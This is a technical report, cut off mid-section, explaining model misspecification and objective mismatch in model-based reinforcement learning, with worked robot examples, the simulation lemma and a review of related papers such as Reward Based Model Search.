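# Model misspecification and objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning

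## What is a learned dynamics model, and when is it misspecified?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions lead to high reward. The agent fits a dynamics model, a function or probability distribution that predicts the next state of the environment (and often the reward) from the current state and action. It then uses the model to plan its actions. Roboticists like the approach because trials on real machines are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and a model lets the agent learn more from each trial.

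Often, no model that the learner could output matches the environment, however much data it has. The class of models is then misspecified. The learner also usually fits its model to predict well, although the agent needs a model that leads to good choices. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this second problem objective mismatch. Either problem can occur without the other, though many systems have both.

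### A robot with two routes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution $M(s'\mid s,a)$ over next states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a courier robot at a depot has one parcel to deliver and can either cross a frozen pond or follow a paved path. Crossing the pond is quick and gives a reward of 10 on delivery, but if the robot slips, the parcel falls through the ice and the job ends with no reward. The path gives a reward of only 8 because the parcel arrives late, but if the robot slips there, it is back at the depot one step later and can try again. The robot slips with probability 0.5 on the ice and 0.1 on the path. There are three states (depot, delivered, lost) and two actions,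 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for 0.9 of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. "Always take the ice" has value $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ at the depot. The path needs slightly more work, since a slip leads back to where the robot started. The tool for this is the Bellman update, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

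$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi V)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim M}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right].$$

For the path policy, this comes to $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times V(\text{depot})$, or $7.2 + 0.09V$. Repeated updates from an initial guess of 0 give 7.2, then 7.85, and converge to about 7.91, which is higher than the ice policy's value of 5.

### Fitting a model and planning with it

A robot that does not know how slippery the ice is can learn a model of the dynamics from experience. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method as a loop in which the agent acts and stores the transitions, updates the model, updates the policy with the model's help, and repeats. The third step is loosely called "planning". *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) lists four uses of a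 model: searching for actions at every step, differentiating through simulated trajectories, improving value estimates, and generating artificial training data for another learner. A simulated trajectory, or rollout, is made by feeding the model's predictions back into the model.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive and the planner normative. Conflating the two makes it hard to tell whether a failure began in the dynamics, the objective or the search.

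A model-free learner estimates the expectation in the Bellman update from real transitions, whereas a model-based learner can draw transitions from its model. On the courier's problem, a model-free robot would keep a running estimate of the reward from each route and never represent slipping at all. If the reward for taking tomorrow's parcel over the ice is 30, a model-based robot can re-plan at once from the slip probabilities it already has, while the model-free robot has to learn the route's new value from experience. The most famous successes of planning are a poor guide to how well this works, because the programs that reached superhuman play in chess and Go had an exact model of the game from the start, as Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, whereas the courier has to learn its model.

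### What the most likely model converges to

The model class $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all models that the learner can output. Most learners choose from it by maximum likelihood, which means taking the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability:

$$\hat M = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_i \log m(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Let $\nu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. As the data grow, the average of that sum approaches an expectation, and the expectation splits in two:

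$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu,M}\left[\log m(s'\mid s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,M}\left[\log M(s'\mid s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,m(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The first term on the right does not depend on $m$, so with unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the data distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2012) base their analysis of model fitting on the same equivalence in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

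Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true environment (or the true value function, for methods that learn one). If it holds, the smallest average divergence is zero, and maximum likelihood recovers the truth in the regions the data cover. The class is misspecified when this assumption fails.

Statisticians have studied misspecified models since at least Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" in Econometrica (1982). Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, shows that most large-sample theory still holds, except that the estimate now converges to the best approximation within the model class. This limit is called the pseudo-true parameter, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the fitting procedure's target all along. Bayesian estimation does not help, because under suitable conditions the Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimates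 converge to the same KL-minimising point, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains.

Suppose the courier robot's designer allows only a single slip probability $q$ for both surfaces. The true probabilities are 0.5 on the ice and 0.1 on the path, so the model class does not contain the truth. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $q$ is the overall frequency of slips in the data, which is 0.14 if a tenth of the recorded attempts crossed the ice. With that model, the planner values the ice at 8.6 and the path at 7.87, so it sends the robot over the ice, where it earns 5 on average instead of the 7.91 it would earn on the path. More attempts in the same proportions would leave $q$ at 0.14. If half the attempts had crossed the ice, $q$ would be 0.3 and the planner would value the path at 7.67 and the ice at 7. The robot would then take the path,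 which is optimal, even though the model is wrong about both surfaces.

On the first data set, the model with $q = 0.3$ predicts worse than the model with $q = 0.14$, but it is still the better one to use. Its average KL divergence from the truth is 0.11, compared with 0.04 for $q = 0.14$.

Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, have names for the two ways of losing return here. Representational bias is the return lost because even the best model in the class leads to a policy worse than the optimal one. Learning bias is the return lost because the training criterion selects a model other than the best one in the class. For the courier with one shared $q$, representational bias is zero, since $q = 0.3$ yields the right route, and the whole loss of 2.91 is learning bias. Now shrink the class to a single model in which nothing ever slips.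 The planner always takes the ice, representational bias is 2.91, and learning bias is zero because there is nothing left to select. (Joseph and colleagues take the distinction from Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, who use "representational bias" differently, for how heavily a learning method depends on a good representation.)

### Four sources of failure

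A learned model can produce bad behaviour because its model class is too small, but three other causes lead to much the same behaviour.

| Source of failure | In the courier's yard | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The class is too small | One slip probability for two surfaces | No |
| There is too little data | Separate probabilities, but only three crossings of the ice, all lucky | Yes |
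| The data come from the wrong places | Separate probabilities, but no crossings of the ice at all | Not if the data never reach the ice; slowly if they seldom do |
| The planner seeks out errors | Fifty routes, each with a small error in its estimate, and the planner takes the one with the most flattering error | Only in so far as it removes the errors |

Ross and Bagnell derived a bound in which all four appear. It concerns expected discounted cost $J$, so lower is better, and it compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$ after $m$ observed transitions:

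$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\mathrm{oc}} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\, H \left[\epsilon_{\mathrm{mdl}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(m)\right], \qquad H = \frac{\gamma\, C_{\mathrm{rng}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound holds with high probability. The term $\epsilon_{\mathrm{mdl}}$ is the smallest average prediction error that any model in the class achieves on the training distribution. It is zero under realizability; otherwise, more data cannot reduce it. The term $\epsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(m)$ is the extra error from finite data, which typically falls like $1/\sqrt{m}$. Each $c$ measures coverage, or how well the data represent the states and actions that a policy visits. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 40% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, its $c$ is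 at least 40. $C_{\mathrm{rng}}$ is the range of possible costs, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{oc}}$ is the planner's suboptimality within the model.

The coverage factors multiply the prediction errors, so poor coverage has no effect when the model is perfect but matters a great deal when it is even slightly wrong. The bound is more useful for showing this relationship than for its numerical value. For example, $H$ is 900 in the courier's yard, although no policy there can lose more than 10.

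The first source of misspecification has been shown to matter in experiments. Abbas and colleagues tested it on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a high bar, by giving the same planning method dynamics networks of different sizes. Planning could speed up learning compared with the model-free baseline when the network was large enough, but it badly harmed learning when the network was too small. They also explain why a common safeguard may miss the problem. Many systems train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but with plenty of data the networks can all agree on the best prediction their size allows, even when it is wrong.

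Reinforcement learning differs most from its parent field, system identification, in how much of the state-action space its data covers. System identification is the engineering discipline of fitting models to machines. Lambert and colleagues observe that it assumes practically unlimited data and trajectories that span the whole space. A reinforcement learner gathers most of its data on the way to its goal and leaves much of the space unexplored.

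If the data seldom reach some region, the model may badly underestimate the costs there, and the optimiser then steers the policy into it. Of the two coverage factors, $c^{\hat\pi}$ is the more troublesome because nobody knows in advance which states the learned policy will visit. The problem is worse with a single neural network, which tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data (*World Models*, 2026). Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to draw half of each new batch of data from a fixed exploration distribution and half from the current policy, after which their guarantee no longer depends on $c^{\hat\pi}$.

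Fresh data of this sort cannot enlarge the model class, though. If the courier has one shared $q$, always follows its current plan, and adds every attempt to its data, it will alternate between the ice and the path forever. Attempts on the ice raise $q$, and the plan switches to the path once ice makes up about 31% of the data. Attempts on the path then lower $q$ until the plan switches back.

The table omits two other problems, randomness in the environment and weak search. However much data the robot has, it cannot predict whether it will slip on a given crossing of the ice, and a correct model gives a slip probability of one half. But if a model predicts only the average next state, planning with it can fail even when that average is exactly right, unless the value function is linear in the state features. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024)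 takes this condition from earlier work. For an example of weak search, *IMWM* (2026), a paper on planning with learned latent models, describes a test that replaced the learned predictor with the true dynamics and kept everything else fixed. Performance barely improved, and on one task it fell, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

### Misspecification without mismatch, and mismatch without misspecification

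A model is misspecified when its class does not contain the environment's true dynamics. Objective mismatch is the difference between what the learner optimises during training (usually likelihood) and what the model is later used to maximise (usually return). *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) notes that "objective mismatch" now has at least one other meaning, but this report always uses it in Lambert and colleagues' original sense.

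We can isolate misspecification by keeping the courier's one-$q$ class and changing the training criterion. Joseph and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates from data the return of the policy each model leads to, then searches for the model whose policy has the highest estimated return, so the model is trained for the same objective it is used for. The class is as wrong as before, but the courier now learns some $q$ above 0.22 and takes the path. Given enough data and computation, any loss that remains in such a case is representational bias.

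Objective mismatch can occur even when the model class contains the truth. Suppose the courier's model has a separate slip probability for each surface, and the true values are 0.1 on the path and 0.5 on the ice. Suppose also that 99% of the data come from the path and that training has so far produced two candidates. The first has the path right but puts the ice at 0.15, while the second has the ice right but puts the path at 0.2. The first has the higher expected likelihood, since its average KL divergence from the truth is about a tenth of the second's, but it sends the robot over the ice. The second leads to the optimal route. More data would eventually correct the choice, because the true pair is in the class and is optimal under both objectives. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone argue more generally that learning the optimal value function also maximises reward when the representation is perfect,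 but that modelling is only a means to that end when it is imperfect. When the class is right, mismatch reduces return only while the model still has errors that affect the robot's decisions.

LeWorldModel learns a latent representation (a compressed internal code for images) by prediction, and its planner picks actions that bring the predicted code close to the code of a goal image. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) starts from a reproduction in which this planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The paper rules out the model's prediction horizon, capacity and amount of training as causes, and concludes that closing the gap required no improvement to the model. Among three saved versions of the model, the one with the worst one-step predictions gave the best long-range planning. A larger model class would have been the wrong fix here, although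 this is not strictly an example of a realizable class (one that contains the true dynamics), since a model can be good enough for a set of goals without matching the true dynamics exactly.

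## Why can the most likely model produce a bad policy?

Maximum likelihood weights a model's errors by how often each situation occurs in the data and by how much the wrong prediction lowers the log probability. Neither weight depends on reward. When the model class is misspecified, the learner has to accept errors somewhere, and maximum likelihood does not keep them out of the states where they change what the agent does. Two invented examples show this, the first because of where the data come from and the second despite perfect coverage.

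### Two rooms and one probability

A robot works in two rooms, each with a ditch across the floor. A jump over the ditch succeeds with probability 0.9 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 2. Success pays 1, failure costs 4 and staying put pays 0, so a jump that succeeds with probability $p$ is worth

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The true value of jumping is 0.5 in room 1 and −3.5 in room 2. The robot should jump in the first room and stay put in the second.

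Now suppose the model class, like the courier's, allows only one probability for both places, and 90% of the recorded jumps come from room 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the planner values a jump at 0.10 in either room. The robot therefore jumps in room 2, where it loses 3.5 on average. It would have stayed still if the shared probability had been below 0.8.

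Whether 0.82 is a bad choice of model depends on where the robot works. The class can produce only two policies, jumping everywhere and staying everywhere. If a tenth of the robot's jobs are in room 2, as in the data, jumping everywhere earns $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.10$ per job, which is better than staying everywhere. In that case, maximum likelihood has found the best model available, and the shortfall from the optimal 0.45 is all representational bias. If more than one job in eight is in room 2, staying everywhere is better. If the robot works only in room 2, the whole loss of 3.5 is learning bias.

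In the first case, the model's 0.10 matches the robot's real average because the value of a jump is linear in $p$ and the fitted $p$ is an average over the data. In problems with many steps, values are usually not linear in the transition probabilities, and the policy affects which states the agent visits. Matching the proportions once therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's predicted value will match the real average.

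The loss in room 2 can grow without limit, but only if the penalty for failure, $C$, and the fitted probability of success, $\hat p$, rise together. A jump there really loses $0.9C - 0.1$, which grows with $C$, but the planner recommends jumping only while $C$ is below the fitted odds of success, $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. With $\hat p = 0.82$, that limit is $0.82/0.18 \approx 4.6$. In the table, $\hat p$ rises because room 1 becomes safer and supplies more of the data, while room 2 stays the same.

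| Success rate in room 1 | Share of data from room 1 | Fitted probability | Penalty | Jump's value in the model | True value in room 2 | Average error of the fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.82 | 4 | 0.10 | −3.5 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.981 | 50 | 0.04 | −44.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 500 | 0.05 | −449.9 | 0.0018 |

The model's average error falls by a factor of 80, but the loss grows by a factor of more than 100. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because the coverage factor for a robot that works only in room 2 rises from 10 to 1,000 and the range of possible costs rises from 5 to 501.

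*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) similarly shows that standard algorithms such as Q-learning can converge to policies arbitrarily worse than the optimal one when they learn from a misspecified model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, add that a model can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one rare, crucial transition. Optimisation then produces a policy that visits that transition repeatedly.

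### Room for only one rule

More balanced data would keep the robot still in room 2, just as it sent the courier along the path, but no rebalancing helps in the second example.

This time the robot must pass through ten rooms in a row. Each room has two doors. One leads on and the other ends the run, and a mark on the wall determines which is which. Each room also has a display, unrelated to the doors, that cycles through four patterns in a fixed order. Each time the robot tries a door, the model must predict whether the door leads on, which is one bit, and which pattern comes next, which is two bits. The model has enough capacity to learn the rule for the doors or the rule for the display, but not both. For the rule it doesn't learn, the best it can do is predict the overall frequencies, one half for each door or one quarter for each pattern. The data contain every combination of mark, pattern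 and door equally often.

| What the model learns | Probability it gives to what really happens | Average KL divergence from the truth | Chance of passing ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/1024 |
| The doors | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 |

Learning the display reduces the negative log-likelihood by two bits per transition and learning the doors reduces it by one, so maximum likelihood selects the display model. More data strengthens this preference, because after $n$ transitions the display model is $2^n$ times as likely as the door model. Under the display model, the two doors in every room appear equally good, so the planner chooses at random and picks the right door ten times in a row with probability $1/1024$. Since the class also contains a model that never fails, the lost performance is entirely due to learning bias. Every transition includes both a door and a pattern,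 so the training criterion has to change, as collecting data elsewhere or weighting it differently would not help.

Dann and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a television plays static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the television still gives every policy its true value, but it scores badly on any measure of how well it predicts the whole scene. They also sketch an argument that a model of limited capacity, fitted by likelihood, might distort the relevant dynamics in order to fit the noise. Static is probably a mild case, though, because it is unpredictable. A model can gain only by matching the static's overall distribution, which may take little capacity. A television showing a film would be worse, because each frame largely follows from the last, and a model can improve its likelihood a lot by learning how.

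*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of limited model capacity by comparing models fitted by likelihood with models trained for the agent's return, an example of decision-aware model learning. The first test used a problem with two states and two actions. Everything was computed exactly and every state-action pair had equal weight, so neither sampling error nor poor coverage could explain a difference in return. The researchers restricted the model class by limiting how large the model's parameters could be. When this limit excluded the true model, the model trained for return led to a higher return than the one fitted by likelihood.

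Nikishin and colleagues then moved to cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a cart must keep a pole balanced, and shrank the model's network to as few as one hidden unit. In one run at that size, the return-trained model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions, yet the agent reached the optimal return of 500. A likelihood-trained model of the same size used its capacity to model the fluctuations in velocity, and its agent did much worse. The return-trained models had a higher squared prediction error than a randomly initialised network. These problems are small, chosen to allow controlled experiments, but the researchers report similar findings on a simulated running robot.

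### Reward Based Model Search

The idea of choosing a model by the return it leads to is not new. According to Nikishin and colleagues, earlier work in optimal control and econometrics had noted that identifying the true parameters can be suboptimal when the model class is limited. They count Joseph and colleagues among the first to address objective mismatch. Joseph and colleagues presented their algorithm, Reward Based Model Search (RBMS), at a robotics conference in May 2013.

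RBMS treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as an indirect description of a policy, since each setting of $\theta$ leads through the planner to a policy $\pi_\theta$. It then searches for the setting with the highest return:

1. Choose one parameter and plan with three models: the current one, one with the parameter raised by a step $\delta$, and one with it lowered by $\delta$.
2. Estimate the real return of the three policies from recorded data.
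3. Move to the better neighbour if it improves on the current model, and repeat until neither does. Then go on to the next parameter.
4. After a pass through all the parameters, halve $\delta$ and start again, stopping when $\delta$ is small enough.

The whole search runs many times from random starting points, and once from the maximum-likelihood model.

The second step is the difficult one, because the recorded data come from other policies. Joseph and colleagues solve this with model-free Monte Carlo, an existing method that builds artificial episodes from real transitions. Each episode begins at the starting state. The method finds the recorded transition whose state and action are closest to the current state and the policy's action there, moves to the state that followed in the data, and repeats, never using a transition twice. The estimate is the average return over ten such episodes.

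The estimate's bias is at most the data's sparsity times a constant that depends on how smoothly the dynamics, rewards and policy vary. Sparsity is the largest distance from any point in the state-action space to its $k$-th nearest recorded transition, where $k$ is the number of artificial episodes times their length. With infinitely dense data, sparsity goes to zero and the estimates become exact. If computation is also unlimited, the search can examine every model in the class, so RBMS is guaranteed to find the one with the highest return.

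With finite data, Joseph and colleagues claim only that a search started from the maximum-likelihood model does no worse than that model in expectation. Even this claim may be too strong, because the bound applies to one policy at a time, whereas the search compares many and tends to favour those whose returns are overestimated. They leave a guarantee that holds with high probability to future work.

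One experiment by Joseph and colleagues closely resembles the two rooms. In mountain car, a car has to climb the hill on the right of a valley and loses 1 point per time step, up to 500. They added a second valley on the left with different dynamics, but gave the model one set of parameters for both. They also put a rock on the slope that slowed the car, and no model in the class could represent it. With 5,000 episodes of data and a small rock, the maximum-likelihood model never got the car to the goal and scored −500. Removing the left valley's data by hand raised the score to −181. RBMS scored −111 with all the data, about as well as a planner with the true dynamics.

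In their version of cart-pole, a downward wind pushes on the pole, but the model class doesn't include wind. Its three parameters are the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 500, after 10,000 episodes of training data.

| Wind strength | Maximum likelihood | RBMS | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
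| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

At a wind of 0.3, maximum likelihood's return is 370 points below the true model's. RBMS recovers 342 of those points with the same three parameters, so at least 342 points of the loss came from learning bias. More data did not help maximum likelihood, whose return at a wind of 0.2 stayed between 171 and 185 from 50 episodes to 20,000. A large table of transition probabilities, which can represent the wind, matched the true model, but only after about 50,000 episodes. RBMS was close to its own best after 500.

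The last experiment used a real machine, a flat plate hinged to a motorised cart in a channel of flowing water. The controller had to keep the plate pointing upstream against a current that tended to turn it around. The training data were 316 episodes, about 45 minutes in total, from hand-designed controllers that never kept the plate stable for more than a few seconds. The model class was the ordinary three-parameter cart-pole, which does not model the water. The maximum-likelihood controller kept the plate stable for 0.8 seconds on average, while the RBMS controller kept it stable for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials.

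That is strong evidence that a very wrong model class can still contain a useful model, but weaker evidence that RBMS works as a general method. The designer has to supply a distance function for judging which recorded transitions are close, which is feasible for four physical quantities such as position and angle but much harder for camera images. All three experiments used only two or three parameters. Each step of the search requires solving new planning problems, and the random restarts multiply the computation, so the procedure would be infeasible for a neural network with millions of weights. Later decision-aware methods mostly replace this search with a loss that gradient descent can minimise.

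### When a wrong model does no harm

At a wind of 0.1, the cart-pole model was already misspecified, but maximum likelihood scored as well as RBMS. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* starts from a similar observation, that agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still very inaccurate.

The explanation is that a choice depends only on which action has the highest value. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ in some state and acting optimally afterwards, and let $\hat Q(a)$ be the value according to the model. The action gap $g$ is the difference in true value between the best action $a^*$ and the second best, as Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define it. Suppose every action's value is wrong by less than $g/2$. Then for any other action $a$,

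$$\hat Q(a^*) > Q(a^*) - \tfrac{g}{2} \ge Q(a) + \tfrac{g}{2} > \hat Q(a),$$

so the agent still chooses $a^*$. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same rule in reverse: an error of size $\Lambda$ can change the choice only in states where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$. If such states are rare, value errors cost little. Farahmand's bound on the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^{1+\zeta}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest value error and $\zeta \ge 0$ is higher when small gaps are rarer. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

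The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In room 1, the gap is 0.5 and the model undervalues jumping by 0.4, which is more than half the gap. The robot still rightly jumps, because the model's value for staying is exactly right and the error on jumping can therefore be anything up to the full gap. In room 2, the gap is 3.5 and the error is 3.6, which exceeds the full gap.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example in which the model's error is far larger than the gap between the options' rewards, yet the agent still chooses correctly. The agent chooses between two options with true rewards of 20 and 18, but its model assumes that the rewards are $3\theta$ and $\theta$ for some number $\theta$. Even the closest such model is off by 8.5, while the true rewards differ by only 2. However often the agent samples each option, though, a least-squares fit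 gives a $\theta$ between 6.7 and 18, and any positive $\theta$ makes the first option look better. They prove that standard algorithms learn to choose well whenever the fitted model identifies the best option under every possible weighting of the data. This result is consistent with the lower bounds for misspecified classes, because those bounds concern the hardest problem at a given distance from the class.

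The agent in this example is robust, but it is also lucky. If the rewards were 18 and 20 instead, every least-squares fit would still favour the first option, and the agent would be wrong however much data it had. Models with a negative $\theta$ favour the second option, and the class contains them, but they predict that both options lose money, so no fit to positive rewards would select one.

A similar argument works for whole policies. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) considers a finite set of policies in which the best is better than every suboptimal one by at least $\Delta$. A planner that picks from this set loses either nothing or at least $\Delta$, so any proof that it loses less than $\Delta$ is a proof that it loses nothing. For a model with prediction error $\eta$, this happens when

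$$\eta < \frac{\Delta^2}{2\ln 2\;\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the error can count against any one policy. The square makes this demanding. If values range from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 10, the prediction error has to be below about 0.0007. The set also has to be finite, because randomising between a good and a bad policy can produce a policy as close to the best as one likes, and then there is no gap.

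Errors also matter less in states the agent seldom visits. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) shows that suitably designed model-based methods can tolerate large errors in some states as long as the average error over the states a policy visits is small. In the two-room example, this condition would hold for the robot that works mostly in room 1, but not for the one that works only in room 2.

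When the gap between two actions' values is very small, the agent may well choose the wrong one, but it loses little by doing so. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that the damage comes from gaps about as large as the value errors, when neither is small. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that can repeatedly eat cake, which is pleasant now but worth slightly less in the long run than abstaining. If this gap is $\epsilon$, a value error of $\epsilon$ is enough to make the agent eat at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy. Because the agent repeats the mistake, it loses more than the gap, about $1.8\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9. This loss is still small if $\epsilon$ is small.

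A large gap is not always safe either, because errors spread from one state to another. If a bad action leads to states whose estimated values are far too high, the action's own estimate will also be too high, and it can look best even though its true value is far lower.

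## How do prediction errors grow over a rollout?

In a rollout, an error at one step becomes part of the input at the next. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration.

### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy $\pi$, and suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $V$ be the policy's value function in the environment $M$ and $\hat V$ its value function in the model $\hat M$. Each equals its own Bellman update. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract the average of $\hat V$ over the real next states:

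$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the same gap one step later, in a state that the policy reaches in the real environment. The second is the model's error in this one step. Replacing the first term by the same formula, over and over, leaves only one-step errors with weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, $\gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the real environment, with later visits discounted. Then, from the starting state $s_0$,

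$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big].$$

No value exceeds $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Each inner sum is therefore at most $V_{\max}$ times the L1 distance between the two distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. (It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the total-variation distance.) The result is the lemma as it appears in Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*:

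$$|V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\|M(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big].$$

With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $V_{\max}$ is 100 and the multiplier is 10,000. An average L1 error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 100, which is the maximum possible return, so the bound is useless. An average error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 1.

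Jiang describes this growth as linear in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same formula as quadratic. The descriptions differ because $V_{\max}$ already contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Jiang counts separately, so the bound is linear relative to the largest possible return.

### How tight is the bound?

A factor of two comes off at once. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting $V_{\max}/2$ from every value leaves the inner sum unchanged but halves the largest number in it. Lobel and Parr start from this halved version and show that it is still loose when the error is large. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further share $\epsilon/2$ of the total probability at every step, where $\epsilon$ is the L1 error. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the model would have misplaced everything after 200 steps.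 In fact, each step keeps at least a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of whatever overlap remained between the real and predicted distributions, so after 200 steps at least 37% of the probability is still in the right place. If $\epsilon$ limits the error in every state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

| L1 error | Jiang's form | Halved form | Lobel and Parr's bound |
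|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the bound in the last column, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. In their example, the real environment stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model moves with probability $\epsilon/2$ per step to a state with reward 0.

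The improvement depends on the error being small in every state. Suppose the model's only mistake is at the first step, where it sends half the probability to the worthless state. The L1 error there is 1, and the first step has a weight of 0.01 in $d^\pi$, so the average error is again 0.01. But the value error is 49.5, which equals the halved bound, so a learner that controls only its average error can't rely on the 33.1.

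Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr to argue that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is structurally tight. They conclude that improvements must come from the learning objective. This is fair for small errors, where the halved bound is the best linear approximation. But at an error of 0.1 in every state, the halved bound overstates the worst case almost sixfold.

All these figures are for one fixed policy. If the agent instead adopts the policy that is optimal in the model, its loss compared with the truly optimal policy can be up to twice as large, because the model may underestimate the value of the truly optimal policy and overestimate the value of the adopted one.

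### Why errors compound worse in practice

According to Jiang, linear growth is the best possible in general from data on single transitions, and popular model-free methods often have a quadratic bound for finding a good policy. Yet practitioners report that errors compound much worse in model-based learning. Jiang suggests this is because the usual training losses do not make the lemma's one-step error small.

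In theory, the learner fits a stochastic model by maximum likelihood. If the model class contains the true dynamics and there is enough data, the KL divergence from the true dynamics becomes small, and the L1 distance is at most $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ by Pinsker's inequality. Because of the square root, guaranteeing an L1 error of 0.0001 requires a divergence of 0.000000005. In practice, most deep learning systems fit a deterministic function $f(s,a)$ and minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the observed next state.

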